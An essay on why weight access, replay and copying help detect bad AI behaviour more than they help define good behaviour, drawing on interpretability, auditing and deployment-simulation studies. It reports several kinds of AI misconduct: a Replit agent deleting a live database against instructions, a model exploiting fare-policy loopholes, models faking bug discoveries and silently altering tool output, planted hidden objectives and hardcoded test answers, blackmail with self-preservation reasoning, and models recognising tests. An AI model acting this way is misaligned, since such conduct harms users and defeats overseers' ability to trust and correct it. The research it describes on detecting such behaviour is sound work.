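# Why inspecting and rerunning AI systems helps detect bad behaviour more than define good behaviour

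## Checking a system and deciding what it should do

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety spend much of their time checking how AI systems behave and deciding how they should behave. To check a model, they can read the numbers inside it, rerun it from an earlier point, and copy it as often as their computers allow. Few engineers in other fields can do all of this with the things they test. This access helps much less with deciding how a system should behave, and two incidents from 2025 begin to show why.

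In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a software company's live database. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as writing text.) Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that this happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes. Fortune (2025) quoted the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and listed the repairs, which included automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The remaining questions were factual: which commands ran, what led up to them, and how to prevent a repeat.

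The other incident took place in a simulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document on performance and safety released with the model. In a test called τ²-bench, the model played a customer service worker at an airline whose policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. Simulated customers asked for changes anyway, in one case after a death in the family, and the grading rubric required a flat refusal. The model instead found that the policy let any passenger change cabin class and let passengers in the better cabins change flights, so a customer could pay for an upgrade and then move the flight. In other runs the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

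Anthropic's own documents differ on whether the model behaved well. The system card describes the upgrade as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The release announcement, as quoted in a blog post titled *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the same manoeuvre "insightful (and legitimate)". *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a further line in which the company said the model was marked as failing because the test's writers had not anticipated this kind of help. A real airline might be glad to sell the upgrade. It might also find that the restrictions on its cheapest fares no longer worked, especially if customers moved back to the cheap cabin afterwards, which the model's plan allowed. Anthropic has a record of what the model did, including its written reasoning, but that record does not settle whether the model behaved well.

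### From target to specification to system

Some vocabulary keeps these two problems apart. The *target* is what the people responsible want from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is a stated standard of behaviour that is meant to express the target; the word also covers the work of producing one. An instruction to change nothing during a code freeze is a specification, and so is an airline's fare policy, or the long document in which an AI developer sets out how its models should behave. The three things form a chain:

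target → specification → system

*Verification* checks whether a system meets a given specification, while *validation* checks whether the specification expresses the target. At Replit, the specification was fine, but the system violated it. In the airline test, the model followed the wording of the policy, but that wording may not have expressed what the airline wanted.

The airline test had two specifications, the policy that the model read and the rubric used to grade it, and they disagreed. Such disagreements are fairly common. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench, the predecessor of the test that Anthropic used, lists known faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and notes that some answer keys contradict the written policy, for example by including flight cancellations that the policy forbids.

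A score on such a test is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target when developers train, select or grade a model. People act on proxies, so the details of a test can affect their decisions. On the original airline tasks, Anthropic measured 70.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then corrected several faults in the tasks and the grading, including the policy loopholes, and the same models scored 87.8% and 77.4% respectively. The loopholes explain an unknown part of the rise, since the corrections covered other faults too. But a buyer choosing between the two models would have drawn a different conclusion from each version of the test.

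### What overseers can do with a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called *weights* (or parameters). The program turns incoming text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it can pick the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations are new each time. The activations are the closest thing to a record of what happened inside the model as it produced a particular answer.

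*Training* is the process that sets the weights. A training program repeatedly has the model produce an output, scores it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the score is a *reward*, a number that a person, another model or a piece of code assigns to what the model did. A reward is therefore a proxy too. A *transcript* is the written record of a run. It contains the instructions, the model's replies, any reasoning it wrote out, the commands it issued and their results.

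An *affordance*, here, is something that the nature of a system lets its overseers do with it. Three of them matter for AI models.

- *Weight access* is the ability to read and change a model's weights and the activations they produce.
- *Replay* means running a system again from a recorded state, either unchanged or with one factor altered.
- *Copying* means making further instances of a model with the same weights.

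Anthropic did something close to a replay with the airline test. It changed the policy text to rule out any path to a modification, ran the model again, and found that the workarounds had gone. Copying a model makes another kind of check easy. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions looking for bias by running multiple instances of a model on slightly different inputs, much like asking the same applicant the same question under two names.

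Not everyone has all three. A company that rents a model over the internet can usually rerun its own requests, but the developer keeps the weights. An agent's surroundings are also harder to restore than the agent itself. Replaying the Replit incident, for example, would require a copy of the database as it was before the deletion.

### Employers, bridge builders and aircraft certifiers

An employer has none of these tools. She can interview employees, watch them work, read what they produce and dismiss them, but she can't read their brains, replay a situation with a differently worded email to see whether they would act differently, or compare hundreds of copies of the same person. Employers still manage with very incomplete instructions because new staff have spent their lives learning roughly what other people mean. Language models have learned a good deal of this from text (the airline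 agent remarked on a customer's bad news in its written reasoning), but it is far less clear how much an overseer can rely on it in a model than in a colleague.

A bridge builder is better placed to check his work. He can calculate loads, pull samples of steel apart and park lorries on the finished span. He can't let the real bridge fall down a thousand times under slightly different conditions, or restore it to how it was before a collapse and swap one bolt, though scale models and simulations can approximate this. But almost everyone agrees that a bridge should stand up, even if they may disagree about where it should go and who should pay for it.

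Aircraft certification comes closest to the AI case, since much of a modern aircraft is software. Engineers can read that software, rerun it on a test rig and copy it at no cost, so these abilities are not unique to AI. But programmers wrote each line of a flight control program for a reason, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can give assurance for traditional software because they know exactly how it works. A language model's weights come from training, and a developer can inspect every one of them and still have little idea why the model does what it does. Much research aims to explain this, and the value of access to the weights depends on how far that research has succeeded.

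A whole aircraft, with its crew and weather, is no easier to replay than a bridge. This matters because safety is a property of the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

### An old distinction in engineering

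Engineers separated verification from validation long before language models existed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls independent verification and validation a mature discipline, and cites an engineering standard for judging whether the checkers are technically, managerially and financially independent of the builders. The paper also draws on an older distinction by the software researchers Zave and Jackson between requirements, specifications and assumptions about the domain. The assumptions matter because a program can meet its specification and still fail the people who wanted it if the specification relies on a false assumption about the world.

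Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked for decades on assurance for critical systems such as flight controls, divide the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and validate those requirements by establishing that they deal with all the hazards. The safety requirements are a specification in the sense above. The engineers then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and argue the whole case to whoever must approve it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace every one to the validation of requirements, often together with earlier steps or wider organisational failures. Their example is MCAS, the flight control software in the fatal 737 MAX crashes, where the process had not dealt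 with the chance that a single faulty sensor would mislead the system.

They state this without going through the accidents one by one, so it is better taken as the judgement of two experienced practitioners than as a statistic. It also describes a field that has become very good at verification, by slow and expensive means, so the remaining failures will naturally come from deciding what a system should do. AI developers are not as good at verification. Bloomfield and Rushby think that learned systems are hard to verify because nobody has strong knowledge of how they operate in a given instance. General-purpose models also make it hard to decide what the system should do, because their developers don't know what they will be used for. Bloomfield and Rushby write in the systems engineering paper that for an agent that does whatever a person at a computer might do, it is "not easy to specify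 correctness, nor to check for it".

AI researchers have adopted the same division of labour. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It uses the engineers' old questions, "did I build the right system?" for validation and "did I build the system right?" for verification. Its definition of validation is a little wider than the one above because it covers the finished system as well as the specification. The document puts attacks on a model through its internal weights under verification, along with interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from the inside. It puts conflicting preferences, the boundaries of acceptable behaviour, and disagreement between people under specification and validation. It calls disagreement between people "a fundamentally unsolvable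 problem", but adds that voting and similar procedures can manage it.

Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points, doesn't fit this split. *The Singapore Consensus* also lists it as a way to validate specifications, where testers would look for loopholes in the standard itself. The paper treats this largely as future work, but if it succeeds, developers will learn something about their specifications as well as their systems from repeated runs.

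### How strong a claim the evidence can carry

The claim to test is therefore that access to a model helps more with checking whether the system meets its specification than with checking whether the specification matches the target. One reason to expect this is that verification takes the specification as given.

This holds even if checking is hard. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety claims that governments now ask developers to support, argues that the means of verifying those claims only partly exist, and that people routinely treat weak evidence as more conclusive than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the alignment of opaque models intractable; they prefer to put external checks around an untrusted model. But in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* they also hold that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, and that assurance needs a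 thorough understanding of a system's internal design. Access is valuable because that understanding requires inspecting the system's internals.

It would count against the comparison if developers mostly learned what their specifications should say from running and inspecting models, and seldom from asking or arguing with the people concerned. The airline test is some evidence of this, since Anthropic found the loopholes in the policy by watching a model use them. But further runs would not have shown Anthropic whether to tighten the policy, on the view that the airline wanted no changes by any route, or to fix the rubric and credit the model.

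The comparison would also weaken if the advantage in checking turned out to be small, either because weights stay unreadable in practice or because models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even if the comparison holds, it might not matter much, because a developer who can notice mistakes early and undo them easily may never need to specify fully what the system should do.

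## What reading a model's weights and activations can detect

To learn anything from a model's activations, researchers have to turn them into a claim, such as that the model recognised a test. They usually record activations, find a pattern in them, attach a meaning to the pattern, test that meaning by changing the activations, and then judge whether what they found is bad.

### From numbers to a finding

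An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the first four steps work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a vector. The researchers recorded the vectors at the token just before the answer.

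Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a concept as a *direction*, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues had calculated a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and they ranked the tokens by how strongly their directions were present. "Soccer" ranked highly, and the model then answered "Soccer".

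The direction might still have been a by-product that had no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced "Soccer" in the vectors with an equal amount of "Rugby" and let the model continue, and it answered "Rugby".

It doesn't matter which sport a model picks, so this experiment never reached the fifth step, but other cases did. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery, and the word "fake" appeared in its activations as it did so. "Fake" also appeared, alongside "injection" and "fraud", when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had fabricated. The researchers needed the transcript to tell that the word related to the model's own deception in the first case and the tester's in the second.

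Sometimes even the transcript isn't enough to judge whether the model behaved badly. In another test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling anybody. The word "secret" appeared right after the wrong output. Some users would be happy to get the correct value, but others would want to know that their tool was broken.

Some of these steps depend on people's standards more than others do. Recording activations involves little human judgement beyond the choice of prompts. Finding a pattern can involve much more, because some methods learn from examples that people have labelled. The intervention is the most objective step, because it tests whether the model's answer changes. The final judgement depends almost entirely on what people want from the model.

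### Linear probes and their false alarms

A *linear probe* is the simplest tool for finding a chosen concept. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, and the w's and b are the probe's coefficients. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, labels them, and has a computer find the coefficients that best separate the two groups. Probes take little compute to build and run. But each one measures only a concept a researcher specified, and, as Gurnee and colleagues note, it may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

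Suppose a developer runs such a probe on 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive (these numbers are invented). The probe catches 95 of the deceptive transcripts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 999, so only about 9% of the transcripts it flags are deceptive. A stricter threshold might catch 70 deceptive transcripts with about 100 false alarms, which would raise that share to about 41%. The better threshold depends on how much work it takes to review a flagged transcript and how much harm a missed deception could do.

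The labels matter at least as much as the threshold. Suppose 500 of the "honest" transcripts contain flattery, where the model praised work it had internally marked as poor, and the probe flagged 200 of these. The developer then decides that flattery counts as deception.

| | Flattery doesn't count | Flattery counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 100 | 600 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 295 |
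| Hit rate | 95% | 49% |
| False alarms | 999 | 799 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 27% |

The model, the probe and the 1,094 alarms are the same in both columns. The hit rate nearly halved because the developer changed the definition of deception.

### Finding patterns without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to find directions without deciding beforehand what they should mean. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

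h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions in the dictionary, and the f's measure how strongly each one is present. Training penalises the network for reconstructing the activation badly and for using too many features at once, so nearly all of the f's are zero for any given token. This method could find a problem that nobody had thought to label. However, it takes a lot of compute, and the features are unlabelled, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

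Other tools put activations into words directly. The *logit lens* takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer into a choice of token. This works poorly in early layers, which seem to arrange information differently from late ones. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the *Jacobian lens*, corrects for the difference. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

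J = average of (change in last layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a matrix (a grid of numbers) that converts a vector from this layer into its rough equivalent in the last layer. The usual final step then turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it says them this time.

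The researchers also tested how much these directions influence what the model can report. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

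This let the researchers find things that ordinary testing had missed. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its activations, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed 28 directions linked to this recognition, the model made such remarks in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing so many directions may also have affected the model in other ways, so 7% is not a good estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office. But the original score of zero depended in part on the model recognizing the test.

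A clean reading from the lens is much weaker evidence than an alarming one. The lens can only label concepts that are single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out well-practised bad behaviour automatically, without using the representations that the lens can read.

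An *activation oracle* is a second model that researchers train to answer questions about the first model's activations in ordinary sentences. It can describe relationships that a list of words can't, but it takes more compute and may produce a plausible description that has no basis in the activations.

### Blind tests with planted behaviours

To test whether these methods help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often use *reward models*, which score answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing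 so.

Teams of people then investigated the model with either black-box access, limited to prompts and replies, or white-box access, which also included the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of their access from the effect of their skill. The paper also cites a game from the same year in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

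Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the model from the 2025 game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a plain multiplication problem, and neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew what to look for. Most of the other words were ordinary ones like "chat" and "assistant", so an investigator who didn't know the answer might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

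Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and implanted one of 14 behaviours in each. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while behaving normally with everyone else.

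The researchers implanted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One method also penalised confessions, and it produced more secretive models. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, usually had one other tool, and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

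The best tools did not use the model's activations. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's reply. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, and with *text completion* it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each helped only in a "scaffolded" version, in which another model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the investigator the results.

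| Tool, in addition to chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On one such model, the investigator found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. Among the more secretive models, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on average.

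Part of the problem was the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces good evidence when tested on its own but doesn't improve the agent's results. The agent sometimes ignored a tool. For example, it never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty also often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent into investigating them.

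The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers and presenting the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results are a reason not to assume that more access means better detection. They are weaker evidence about what white-box tools could do for a skilled human team or a stronger agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. The test may also overstate how well white-box tools work, because narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces in a model. Problems that arise more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

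### What the answer key settled in advance

In both studies, the experimenters wrote down the hidden behaviour before the investigators started looking for it. The investigators didn't see the description, but the scoring depended on it. Such success rates therefore measure how well investigators can find a deviation that someone else has already defined.

A real audit has no such description. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama had quirks of its own before they changed it, so their agent could find a real problem that they hadn't planted and get no credit for it. A developer auditing a model before release would care about that kind of discovery, and would have to decide whether it was a fault.

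Some of the planted behaviours are open to argument. Hardly anyone would defend a secret loyalty to a foreign government, but one of the models "always flatters the user in a sensible and appropriate way", and another cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. A slaughterhouse and an animal charity would probably disagree about whether the animal-welfare model needs fixing, even if a perfect investigator told them both what it does and when.

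### Are language models "white boxes"?

Researchers were arguing about the value of this access well before these experiments. In 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Part of their case was that AI models are "white boxes" while human brains are "black boxes". They argued that if people could observe and modify everything in a brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate which changes to its connections would produce "a desired change in behavior". AI developers can adjust a model's connections directly, while parents and teachers have to rely on example, reward and punishment.

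Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that the label "white box" conflated two facts that everyone should accept. The first is that developers can view every weight and activation in a language model and adjust the weights by gradient descent, the usual training method. Nobody can do this to a brain. The second is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably says "apple" rather than "banana" after some prompt, whereas the designers of an aircraft that pitched left in thin air could probably explain why fairly quickly. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

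Nate Soares made a similar objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). He saw having the weights as a reason for hope, but thought there was a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside. Pope replied that this missed his point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He claimed that people can control a system better by optimising it with access to its weights than without, even if they have no idea how it works.

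Pope and Soares were therefore partly arguing about different things. Soares was right about reading weights and activations, at least in 2023, and newer tools have only partly changed that. The sport experiment showed that a "Soccer" direction was present and affected Claude's answer, but it doesn't explain why the model settled on soccer.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports Pope's point about changing a model. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. When nobody asked for reflections in tests, the model's average score for dishonesty about a fabricated bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers then removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22.

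But optimisation needs a target. In this experiment, the reflections drew on principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In Pope and Belrose's argument, the target is implicit in the word "desired". Gradient descent works equally well whether the score is a good proxy or a bad one.

### The limits of mathematical proof

Every tool so far looks for problems in the runs that someone examines. An overseer might prefer a proof that a model never does a certain thing, whatever the input. Computer scientists have shown that such proofs can be extremely hard to obtain, even with full access to the weights.

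*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several of these results. One concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Verifying even simple properties of such a network is *NP-complete*. An input that violates the property is easy to check once someone supplies it, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether such an input exists.

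Verification is difficult because there are so many combinations to check. Each unit is either on or off, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A verifier can often rule out huge groups of settings at once, but not in the worst case. Großmann's survey also includes stronger results. For one simplified kind of transformer (the design behind today's language models), verification belongs to a class of problems known to be harder than NP-complete ones. For systems that can run any computer program, no procedure can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

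These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that they don't mean every restricted system or property is hard to verify. The networks that a verifier can't handle may be very different from the one a developer wants to check. A developer can also prove a narrower property, such as that small changes to a particular input never alter the output, or use a method that sometimes returns "unknown".

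Finding a fault is easier than proving that there are none, because a single example is enough to show that a fault exists. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator only had to find a few conversations in which a model favoured Anthropic's staff, rather than examine every possible conversation.

A proof also needs an exactly stated property, such as "never outputs a string from this list of passwords". "Treats customers fairly" would first have to be made exact, and a faster verifier wouldn't help with that.

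## What replaying and copying a model can detect

Developers can run a model many times and count its failures, even if they can't prove that it never fails. They can also replay a run with one thing changed to find out what caused a failure, or audit one copy of a model and apply the findings to all the others.

### Counting failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, and no run affects another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That gives

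chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer often has the opposite problem. Her runs were all clean, and she wants to know how high p could still be. The standard answer is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This limit is 3 divided by the number of runs, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. But if people then use the model 10 million times, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures.

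| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 runs show a failure | Failures expected in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |

Copying saves time, since 3,000 copies can do 3,000 runs at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would still take 30 million clean runs.

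The bound also assumes that the runs resemble the model's real work. Asking one question 3,000 times measures only how the model answers that question, and it could still fail on others. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues got a better sample in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. They replaced the older model's last reply in each conversation with one from a new model. A grading model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the model's use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grading model on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

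The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, partly because many of them had barely changed.

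Replays of ordinary conversations also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To find such failures, testers have to search for the situations that provoke them. The number they find this way doesn't estimate how often the failures occur in normal use.

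### What a faithful replay needs

A replay should use the same version of the model, with the same instructions, settings, and tools, and the tools should be in the same state. Models usually choose each token by a weighted random draw, so an exact replay also needs the *seed*, the number the computer uses to generate its random choices. A developer can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token.

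Even then, the model may produce different text from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order in which a computer adds numbers when running a language model depends partly on how many requests it processes together. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who consider this the main reason the same request to an online model can produce different answers. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time.

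The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two words a model picks. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers could diverge completely from that word on.

The researchers tested models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together), with the models always choosing the most likely token. On a set of competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all of this variation. Engineers have written software that keeps the calculations in the same order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026)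 describes systems of this kind that produce identical outputs every time.

Repeating a run exactly matters most when investigating a single incident. It matters less when estimating a failure rate, because the developer wants to know how the model behaves across many runs. An investigator can also avoid much of the difficulty of exact repetition by giving the model the recorded text of the original run up to a chosen point and having it continue from there, as Williams and colleagues did with their conversations.

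Reproducing the setup around the model is often harder. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the replay setup accounted for more of the error than any change in what users were asking.

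Agents are harder to replay because they may make hundreds of tool calls in a single run. Restoring every file and website to its earlier state is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools for 120,000 internal coding runs. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and imitated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the second model didn't have this help. Guessing would give 50%, although a more capable judge might still notice differences.

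### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can know how often a model fails without knowing why. To find a cause, she can change one factor, keep everything else fixed and see whether the failure rate changes. But even an unchanged model's answers vary between runs, so she needs many runs of each version to tell a real effect from chance.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They used a version of the blackmail test described earlier, in which an executive plans to shut down an email assistant. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain off at each sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and had another model sort the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

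They could then compare what happened when a particular idea was present with what happened when the model wrote something else:

importance = D_KL(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with it)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same.

At first, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. But the model often repeated a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea did not return, and counted only those runs. By this measure, sentences in which the model planned what to do had a larger effect than other types. Declarations of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of a few percentage points.

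The experiment is good evidence that the model's sentences about survival did little to cause the blackmail, though someone reading a single transcript could easily have concluded that the model blackmailed the executive to survive. The experiment doesn't rule out a motive that the model never put into words, and Macar and colleagues warn that their method doesn't examine the model's internals.

The kind of change also matters, because a clumsy edit can make a real cause look unimportant. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns, the blackmail rate hardly changed. These sentences often read as out of place, and the model's reasoning continued as if they were absent or soon returned to its earlier plan. When the researchers instead resampled until the model wrote such a sentence itself, the effects were much larger, and for some types of sentence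 the blackmail stopped entirely.

Macar and colleagues also studied how a small model judged applicants for an IT job when only the name on the résumé changed. Models almost never mention race or gender in their reasoning about such decisions, but the names changed which arguments the model made. On average, those differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap between applicants with stereotypically Black female and White male names. The statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

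This method takes a lot of computation. At 100 runs per sentence, testing 50 sentences of reasoning takes 5,000 further runs, and the results apply only to the prompts the researchers chose.

### Tests that differ from real use

All of these methods can measure behaviour in a test accurately and still mislead people about what happens outside it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a paragraph and ask a model what it would do. In one of their examples, a model is told that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. A real agent might have to work out these facts from office emails, files and unrelated chat, and it would act by running commands rather than choosing an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young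 acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well such answers predict the behaviour of agents.

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The model may behave better than it normally would because it expects someone to check, or worse because it realises that nothing in the simulation is real.

In 2025, some models wrote that they were in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share). It also cites Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't include cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

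Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether various transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

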